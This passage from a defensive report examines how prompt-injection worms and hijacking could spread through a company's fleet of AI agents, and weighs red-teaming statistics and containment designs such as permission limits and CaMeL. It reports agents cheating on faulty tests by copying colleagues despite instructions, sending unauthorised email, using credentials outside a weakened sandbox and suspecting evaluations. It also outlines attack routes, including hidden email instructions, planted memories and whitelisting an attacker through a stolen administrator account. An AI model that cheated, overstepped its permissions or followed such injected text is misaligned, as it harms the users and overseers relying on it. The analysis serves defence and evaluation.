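None of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read had the sandbox switched on, although people who publish their settings may not be typical users. A version of the worm adapted for Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, succeeded in 57% of trials. The experiments had no human bystanders and little other message traffic, both of which would probably slow a real outbreak. They also included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the 63% may not apply to a fleet running those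 companies' latest models.

In May 2026, Zha and Wang showed that a worm can cross between different agent programs. They tested three, which they did not name because the developers were still working on fixes. A single message started a worm that spread through three agents in a row, both within each program and across programs, with no further human involvement. This is strong evidence that using different software is not enough to stop a worm. Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, complied every time, but they are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about how newer models would respond.

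Their proposed defence, RTW-A, labels as tainted anything an agent writes after reading untrusted text. It stops the agent from later reading that material while the agent has the power to do harm. It also blocks risky actions, including messages to other agents, after any untrusted read. RTW-A stopped every attack they had demonstrated on one of the three programs, and they prove that no worm can persist if the labels are complete and every read goes through the check. The proof is convincing, but its conditions are hard to meet. An office agent that reads outside mail all day would almost always be tainted, and someone would have to clear its work before it could reply to a supplier.

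### Spread without an attacker

Agents can pick up bad behaviour from each other even when nobody is trying to spread it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so only code that cheated could pass every test. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to report any problem they could not solve.

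Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents that saw a colleague's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. In one experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

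Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The deliberate cheater can't explain all of this cheating, because only six agents could see its work at first, far fewer than 11% of the network. Some agents probably cheated because they saw honest colleagues fail the faulty test. In a separate experiment, seeing such failures raised cheating from 0% to 14%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far a behaviour spreads depends heavily on the task.

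Whether a cheat spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites other work in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't show that all Claude models are safe.

Papadopoulos and colleagues, by contrast, found the spread they studied fairly easy to stop. They used an AI model to develop messages promoting ideas that ranged from whale welfare to AI supremacy, and selected the ones that spread best. They released these among six coding agents and along chains of agents that met in pairs. They also tried messages that asked agents to take a specific action, such as running an unknown script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of those, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents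 almost completely immune, even to new messages the researchers developed to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the idea from their files.

Agents in the two studies had very different things to accept or reject. A message that tells an agent to rewrite its instructions and recruit others looks suspicious and has nothing to do with the agent's job. Vaid's cheat solved the problem the agent was working on, when no honest answer could, and it came from a fellow agent in a record the agent was supposed to use. An agent that used the cheat didn't need to recruit others, because its submission went into the record for them to see.

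The results on warnings from Vaid's experiments and *AgentWorm* are also more similar than they first appear. In Vaid's experiments, a colleague's warning cut cheating to 20% when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated despite the same warning when the record showed that it had. The warnings in *AgentWorm* were probably weaker for a similar reason, because the worm's instructions were in the same trusted file as the warning.

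Warnings may also fail when agents have nothing obvious to notice. *Thought Virus* found that one agent could spread a bias through a network of six, starting from text with no apparent connection to that bias. The bias weakened as it spread but persisted. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour as they played repeated games, and repeating their system prompt often made the drift worse. The office company should therefore test its agents with tempting shortcuts suggested by colleagues as well as with obvious worms.

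### What it takes to show that R is below 1

To support a claim that R is below 1, the company would have to measure c and q in the fleet it runs. Message logs would give part of c, but agents may also have channels that nobody planned. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups for testing agents and found that two supposedly separate containers could exchange text over a default network in one setup, while another blocked this. OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so such channels can matter in practice. The company also needs to know how long agents stay compromised, because every extra hour adds contacts.

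The chance q depends on how the hostile text arrives. Wu and colleagues gave agents a half-finished harmful task and told them to continue. Across four model setups, agents acted harmfully in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The rates on the half-finished tasks are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary message, because the harmful task appeared in the agent's own history. But agents do hand unfinished work to each other, so the company would need a separate estimate of q for these handoffs.

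Even for one fixed attack, a reliable estimate of q takes many trials. To keep the average number of new compromises below one, q must be below 5% for an agent with 20 contacts. If the true figure is 4%, the company needs about 1,000 independent trials to show with 95% confidence that it is under 5%. For a hub with 515 contacts, q must be under 0.2%, and showing that would take about 1,500 trials in which the attack never succeeds.

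These trials would establish R only for the attack the testers used. A real attacker can keep revising the text to raise q, possibly during the outbreak. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a prototype worm that uses a language model to choose a new approach for each target and to change it after a failure. A defender's measurement of R could therefore be out of date within hours. A safety case can reasonably claim that testers with a stated budget failed to raise R above, say, 0.5, which leaves some room for a better attack, but it can't treat 0.5 as a fixed property of the fleet.

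### Dividing the fleet

The company can limit how far a compromise spreads, regardless of q, by dividing the fleet into groups that can't communicate with each other. If it splits its 100,000 agents into 200 groups of 500, a compromise that starts in one group can spread to at most 500 agents, even if every agent obeys every message. An attacker would have to enter at least three groups to exceed the limit of 1,000. With R at 1.2, a large outbreak would reach about 157 agents in its group, so the attacker would need seven such outbreaks, which would take roughly 20 separate entries.

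A few links between groups can undo this. If each of those 157 compromised agents also sends one message to another group and 6% of the messages succeed, there will be about nine new entries, and about three of them (31%) will grow into large outbreaks. Each group with a large outbreak therefore leads to about three more. To bring that number below one, the company would have to allow no more than about one message to another group for every three compromised agents.

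The division also has to cover every way agents influence each other. Nagaraj and Lee show that separating the technical connections does not limit an outbreak if agents can still persuade each other through another channel and the compromise spreads through that channel on its own. For example, the office company might give each group its own memory and tools but leave all the agents on the same email system. It would then need to block or screen mail between agents in different groups, including mail that a person's agent forwards automatically.

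Strict separation makes the agents less useful, because agents in different departments need to share at least some names and available times to arrange a meeting. The company could allow this through a form with fixed fields for the date, time and room, since a date field leaves much less room for hostile instructions than free text does. It would also have to keep the hubs inside group boundaries, which may mean replacing one agent that summarises everybody's work with 200 that each summarise one group's.

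## What red-teaming can show about a fleet

The office company's claim that entry is hard depends mainly on red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with permission. Red-teamers have produced a good deal of evidence about how often they can hijack a single agent, but much less about how much of a fleet they can take over with a single text.

### What an attack success rate measures

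An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed, so it depends on what the testers count as an attempt. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed to make agents running 22 AI models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping for a customer or handling medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, counts about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, which is a success rate of about 3.4%. The paper gives an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, and a session can include many attempts.

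The rate also depends on how the attack reaches the agent. Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they typed to the agent directly and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material it read. The higher figure is the relevant one for the office agents because outsiders can email them but can't chat with them.

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying, and one who emails the same text to all 100,000 office agents gets 100,000 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Some targets are evidently much harder than others, so testers can't calculate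 the long-run rate from the first attempt and have to keep attacking.

Gray Swan ran a second competition with several AI developers, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. All the attacks were indirect, meaning participants hid them in emails, files or web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

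An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. That definition suits a study of deception, but it is too narrow for the office company, which loses the money whether or not the agent mentions it. Only 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions also passed the test for concealment, so it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its official rate.

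The competition was easier than a real attack because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which an outsider usually wouldn't. But it was also harder, since they had to trigger it with one text and one response from the agent, while a real attacker can build up a correspondence over several weeks.

### With and without safeguards

Developers often put safeguards around a model, such as a filter that checks what the agent reads for injected instructions. These safeguards vary widely in how much they help, as shown by Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning on.

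| Test of Claude Opus 4.8 | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Browser: attempts that succeeded | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Browser: scenarios with at least one success in ten attempts | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Computer use: success on a single attempt | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Computer use: at least one success in 200 attempts | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In the browser tests, the safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. The 31.5% figure alone greatly overstates the risk to users of the finished product, which includes the safeguards. But the 0.5% figure depends on the safeguards staying on, and an attacker who reached the management layer might be able to switch them off.

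In the computer-use tests, the safeguards did not significantly change a persistent attacker's success rate. The apparent rise from 50.0% to 57.1% comes from a single case, out of only 14, in which one of 200 attempts got through. One possible reason for the contrast with the browser tests is that the computer-use attacker was a program that could revise its attack after each failure, whereas in the browser tests Anthropic replayed fixed attacks that professional red-teamers had developed against an earlier model, Opus 4.7.

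### When the attacker adapts

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried such attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

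The attacks all followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each comes to working, and revises the best ones. Some attacks used a program that worked by trial and error or trained a second language model to write attacks. Some methods also used the target model's internal calculations, which an outsider would not normally see. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition.

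Two of the defences were designed to keep the model focused on what the user wanted. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Attacks from a standard, older set had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. A program that could revise its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and human participants found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

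The original tests were misleading because they mostly reused attacks that had worked on earlier models, or ran general-purpose attack programs without adapting them to the defence. A defence can block all of these attacks and still have an obvious weakness that none of them was designed to exploit.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much each defence increased the resources an attack needs. Some of the defences might therefore require more resources to beat than an organised criminal group has. The results also come from older models, so the 90% figure is not a forecast for a fleet in December 2026. The results are better evidence about testing methods, and they give a reviewer good reason to reject any safety case that relies on a fixed list of attacks.

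### Results for recent models

By September 2026, the best models resisted most known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks built from Gray Swan's competitions. The Claude models had no safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
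| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most resistant model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable in computer use than its average suggests. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 4.1% of computer-use cases, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in tool use. A company whose agents only call tools therefore has much better evidence that they resist attacks than one whose agents click through websites.

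These results come from attacks that people wrote for other models. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several targets, and Anthropic reports only models that the competitions had not targeted, because targeted models tend to do worse. This makes the comparison between companies fairer, but it does not show how Fable 5.1 would do against someone who spent a month attacking it specifically.

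The choice of attacks can more than double the measured failure rate. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark, and Fable 5 failed 2.8%. After the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, their rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. The later test also passed some requests to an older Claude model, as Anthropic's products do, but Anthropic found that this did not make attacks more successful.

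Other benchmarks might rank the models differently. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement about which were safest, with a score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, and a model can be good at refusing criminals but bad at spotting a doctored email. The office company should therefore support its claims about hijacking with tests of hijacking, and not assume that a model with a good general safety score will pass them.

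### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the company's red team makes 10,000 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that all n = 10,000 fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5% only if p is no more than about 3/n, so the company can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3 in 10,000. If an attacker then made one attempt on each of the 100,000 agents, the company would expect to lose at most about 30.

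The same calculation applies to published results. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. The upper bound is therefore 3/129, or about 2.3% of scenarios, which is a good result but does not show immunity.

The figure of 30 agents is based on the assumption that each agent faces a new attack, drawn at random from the same pool as the tests. It does not apply if an attacker finds one text that works and sends it to every agent.

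Suppose one attack text in 20,000 works. The company's 10,000 trials would then find no working attack about 61% of the time. The attacker rents access to the same model, sets up an imitation of the office agent, and has a program try 60,000 texts. This has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works and, at ten cents a try, costs $6,000.

The number of agents the email hijacks depends on how often an attack that has worked once works again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. At that rate, the email would hijack at least 50,000 agents. The true number would probably be lower, because the reruns used identical conversations, while the office agents have different mailboxes and tasks. But even if the email worked on only one agent in 50, it would hijack 2,000, twice the company's limit.

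One participant in the 2026 competition wrote the most versatile group of attacks, 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. None of those that beat Qwen3 VL, a freely downloadable model, worked on Opus 4.5, so an attacker who practises only on weak models may gain little against a strong one.

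The company could fix the statistics by counting campaigns instead of emails. Its claim is about the chance that an attacker compromises more than 1,000 agents, so a trial should be a skilled team's entire attempt to do that. To show with 95% confidence that a campaign has less than a 1% chance of success, the company would need about 300 campaigns in a row to fail. If each takes 400 hours and costs $80,000, the total is $24 million. The campaigns still would not be independent, because the teams would have read the same papers and tried many of the same ideas.

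Red-teaming alone can't support the 1% figure at any reasonable price. It can support a narrower claim, for example that three experienced teams each spent 400 hours attacking a copy of the fleet and never hijacked more than 0.2% of it. A reviewer would also want to know whether the teams were running out of ideas. Attackers in the 2026 competition were not, since the number of successful attacks on every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

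### Could an agent resist every injection?

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues for this view and objects to the common picture of an injection as an instruction hidden in data. Suppose an email asks an assistant to process a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. Nothing in the email looks like an attack, but the assistant should act only if the approval is real.

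Their argument has four premises:

1. An agent decides whether to act on the basis of what it observes, which includes some facts it has verified and some claims it hasn't.
2. For some action, there is a genuine situation in which the agent should act and an attack in which it shouldn't, and the agent observes exactly the same thing in both.
3. An agent that observes the same thing acts with the same probability, p.
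4. Whatever means of verification the agent has, at least one such pair of situations remains.

The first three premises imply that the agent carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p, so at least one of these probabilities is 50% or higher. An agent that never falls for the false approval also never processes the genuine refund. The fourth premise extends this to every agent, however well equipped.

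The mathematics is simple and correct, so the dispute is about whether identical-looking pairs exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their theorem doesn't prove such pairs exist in every deployment, and that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. They support the fourth premise with an informal argument that an attacker can invent an unlimited range of stories, while each verification method covers only some of them.

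One reply is that the attacker can invent any story, but the office agents can take only perhaps 30 different actions. For payments, the company could require an approval record in its finance system, which no email can create. The agent would check that record whatever the attacker said. Someone might still forge the record, but security would then depend on ordinary access control rather than the agent's judgement.

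Another reply is that one error is usually worse than the other. If wrongly blocking a payment means an employee spends 30 seconds confirming it, and wrongly making one loses $10,000, the agent should nearly always ask first. The two error rates still add up to 1, but wrongly made payments are rare. The original argument is stronger when people want agents to work for hours without interrupting anyone, which is the case that most worries Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian.

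They also tested an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 150 scenarios where its task, such as summarising an inbox, did not authorise it to send email. An attacking model wrote emails to make it send one anyway, and could revise them up to 15 times in each of three separate runs. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails it started from. Without further changes, the best emails worked 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

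The test was harsh on the agents because their instructions let them send email whenever they judged it appropriate and told them not to ask the user first, which ruled out the easiest form of verification. The harm was also limited to an unwanted reply. In a separate experiment with no attacker, when the user said that external messages needed their approval, unauthorised messages fell from 34% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 65% to 12% for GPT-5.2.

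Training against prompt injection did not help with this kind of judgement, and may have made it worse. SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, sent unauthorised emails in 88% of cases where the incoming message claimed authority, compared with 54% for the model it was based on. Two commonly used injection detectors performed close to chance at telling those messages from harmless ones.

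The argument gives the office company a reason not to assume that the entry rate will ever reach zero. It doesn't refute the company's claim, which allows for as many as 1,000 compromised agents.

### Models that suspect a test

All of these results can be misleading if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it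 might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model chooses to do harmful things without an attacker, so the 96% may not apply to tests of prompt injection. A model may also consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. But the figure is high enough that a safety case can't assume the model took the test for real work.

If a model infers that it is being tested, that could bias the red-team result in either direction. The model may be unusually careful in order to pass, which would make the fleet look safer than it is, or it may be careless because it treats nothing as real. The Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests had been told that they were in a simulation, and the most versatile attacks in the 2026 competition also presented the agent's surroundings as simulated.

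Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's recent improvements don't come mainly from models suspecting they are being tested. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, though it voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2. This is only a rough check, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this unspoken awareness inside Opus 4.8, though reducing it had only moderate effects on the model's behaviour.

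The office company can test agents during their real work, which a model's developer often can't do. With its employees' agreement, it could send the same test messages to real inboxes and to agents in the laboratory. Each message would ask the agent for something harmless, such as adding a code word to a summary. If 1% of agents obey in the laboratory and 4% obey at work, the company's other laboratory results are probably too optimistic. A harmless request doesn't show whether the agents would obey a harmful one, so these tests can only supplement the red team's attacks.

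### Attacking the whole fleet

Most tests of a single agent start with a short conversation, show the agent one hostile text and record what it does. Li and colleagues argue that such tests can't predict what happens when agents interact, such as when one agent's error passes through several others. A fleet-level exercise would attack a realistic copy of the whole system, including shared memories, messages between agents, monitors and the staff who respond.

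The copy should include agents that have been running for weeks, because an agent that resists an attack when it first starts may not resist it later. When an agent's working text gets too long, its software often replaces the older parts with a summary, which may leave out a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues also cite research in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the text passed 100,000 tokens.

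The red team would need a goal like a criminal's, such as getting as many agents as possible to send money to one account within two hours. It would be free to combine routes of attack. Separate tests of the email filter and the administrators' accounts might both go well, but they would miss an attacker who steals a junior administrator's password, uses it to add one address to the filter's list of trusted senders, and then emails everyone.

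The observers should record how many agents each text hijacks, because an overall success rate can hide the most important result, a single text that hijacks most of the fleet. Suppose the team sends 200 different texts to 1,000 agents each, and 0.5% of the attempts succeed. Each text may have hijacked about five agents, which would mean about 500 in the full fleet of 100,000, half the company's limit. Or one text may have hijacked all 1,000 agents while the other 199 texts failed, in which case that one text would probably hijack most of the fleet.

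The same exercise can also supply estimates of R and of the containment time.

Published experiments cover parts of such an exercise. Vaid's networks had 256 agents, but no outsider attacked them. Zhang and colleagues released a worm among agents running real software, but in chains of at most five agents. Unit 42 and Zenity attacked the management layer of demonstration systems. In OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, many agents acted together, but they were the attackers. None of these experiments included a team of defenders assigned to detect and stop a takeover of their own fleet.

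A realistic exercise would be expensive, so the company might run only two a year. Passing both would provide almost no statistical evidence that the fleet resists compromise, since a fleet that fails three quarters of such exercises would still pass both about 6% of the time. The exercises are worth running for the failures they uncover, such as a payment permission that nobody had listed, or an off switch that leaves agents running until they finish their current task.

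## Limits on what a hijacked agent can do

Red-teaming can't show that every attack will fail, so the office company also has to argue that a hijacked agent can do little harm. To make that argument, it assumes that an attacker already controls some agents and asks what those agents' permissions and software would still prevent.

### Why limits can be better evidence than behaviour

A limit in the payment software holds even for attack texts that nobody has tried, which a test of a model's behaviour cannot guarantee. Software that refuses any payment above $2,000 does not read the email that persuaded the agent, so the email's wording cannot change the result. Engineers can read the rule, test it with payments of $2,000 and $2,001, and reasonably conclude that it will also refuse $50,000.

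Limits can also fail because someone sets them wrongly, a bug lets a request skip the check, or a supplier later widens them. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports a study of 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail. In six weeks, 931 of them changed. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24, four of which could destroy data. The company therefore needs to read permissions from the live system, not from a design document.

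In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) tested limits separately from the model. Muruaga inserted the attacker's command straight after the agent's first legitimate tool call, rather than trying to fool the agent, and checked whether outside software blocked it. In four simulated settings, the limits reduced the success rate of attacks that sent out data or money from 75–100% to zero. Success fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that destroyed data, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated records. Because the test assumes the model has already been hijacked, a more persuasive attack text wouldn't change these results.

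### Narrow permissions and separate identities

Two harmless permissions can be dangerous together. An agent that may read confidential files and send outside email can leak the files. In Muruaga's system, an administrator lists forbidden combinations, and the software blocks the second step once the agent has taken the first. This stopped all 544 attempts at data theft in another benchmark. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded, so the protection depends on the list being complete. The system also does little against harm from one permitted action, such as paying the wrong supplier. In the same benchmark, 60.4% of such attacks still worked.

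The system also narrows permissions when one agent hands work to another. The second agent gets only the permissions that the first one has and that its own role allows, along with whatever remains of the first agent's budget. Muruaga proves that authority never grows as work passes down the chain, provided the software keeps a running total of what the whole chain has used.

These rules require each agent to have its own identity. Without one, the software can't identify which of 100,000 agents is making a request, and the company can't cancel one agent's access without cancelling everyone's. Shared permissions made the AgentCore attacks possible.

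Keeping passwords and keys away from agents also helps limit what a hijacker can do. *Caging the Agents* describes nine agents at a healthcare company, where an audit found 12 keys in one agent's startup file. In the new design, a separate program beside each agent holds the keys, adds them to approved requests and limits how often the agent can make them. A hijacker can still send requests through this program but can't take the keys and use them elsewhere. Network rules also restrict each type of agent to a short list of outside addresses. The audit also found that the agents ran different software versions with different protections, which would probably be a bigger problem in a fleet of 100,000.

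A list of allowed addresses does not prevent every data leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email at all, a hijacker can hide private data in an ordinary-looking message.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent the most common dangerous combination of properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent fetch the data and send it. Removing any one of the three properties prevents this attack.

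Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or require a person to check drafts to anyone other than trusted recipients. Only the last option would suit the office agents, because they have to read outside mail and need access to their owners' calendars.

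The rule is a good check on a single session, but agents in a fleet can accidentally bypass it when they share memory or messages. The Next Web also describes an experiment in which one email planted a false memory in an agent. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the attacker's instructions without warning the user. A later session could then follow them even if it read no outside mail. Two agents that each have two of the properties can also have all three together if they share a project page. The office company would have to apply the rule to every group of agents and sessions that share memory or messages.

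### One email through CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL, which is meant to keep untrusted text from influencing any decisions. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using one model to plan and another to read. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

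1. The planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address untrusted too, because it came from the email.
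5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The planning model never receives it. The reading model might follow it, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no forwarding step. At most, the attacker can make the reading model return the stranger's address, and the policy then holds the reminder until the user approves it.

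According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee is that the agent's choice of tools, and the order in which it calls them, must follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. The interpreter also enforces the policies on every tool call.

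Fixing the program in advance and enforcing the policies both matter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examined 144 combinations of task and attack from a banking benchmark. In 97 of them, the program for the user's task would never include the step the attacker needed, so fixing the program in advance was generally enough to stop the attack. In the other 47, stopping the attack depended on the policies.

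The guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, and all of them can fail:

- The request and the tool descriptions are honest. A malicious tool description would go straight to the planning model.
- The interpreter tracks untrusted data correctly. Garby and colleagues found cases where it lost track.
- The policies cover every dangerous use. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that tampered with data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with normal policies. None succeeded in its strictest mode, but complete policies are hard to write for real workplaces.

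A poisoned planning model could also write a harmful program without reading any hostile text, leaving the policies as the only safeguard.

CaMeL also can't help much when the user asks the agent to obey a document. If an employee tells an agent to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker has replaced the file, the program is working as intended when it pays the attacker. Garby and colleagues built a successor to CaMeL and proved its central guarantee in Lean, a proof-checking language. Of 1,296 attacks on it, only two succeeded, and both used a replaced file. The agent could mark some untrusted data as acceptable while planning. When it wasn't allowed to do this, the attack failed, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks.

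### Several CaMeL agents together

Running CaMeL on every agent doesn't secure the whole fleet, even when each agent keeps its own guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three CaMeL agents to summarise the database and send the summary to a colleague. The coordinating agent's planning model never saw the instruction, but the program copied the summary into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

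Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this failure can occur in any hierarchy of two or more agents if some tool returns untrusted data and agents can freely pass on results. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so only the instructions reach the receiving agent's planning model. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

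These scores are less convincing than the design itself, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark even without CaMeL. Stronger attacks might have revealed differences between the defences. Multi-CaMeL also covers only agents that each take orders from a single parent. The office agents write to each other and share notes, so covering them would need further work.

### What CaMeL costs

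Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how many harmless tasks the agents completed, with no policies switched on.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the program before seeing any data. If meeting notes refer to a second document, an ordinary agent can open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. Better models seem to write programs that cover more of these cases, though not consistently. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 5 points but Fable 5's by about 21.

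CaMeL completes fewer tasks when its policies are on, as they would have to be in the office fleet. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL running GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% of banking tasks without policies and 37.5% with them. Their own agent completed 75% with its protections always on, though the benchmark has only 16 tasks, so these figures are uncertain. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

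CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where it uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Some attacks that altered what the agent saw on the screen still worked.

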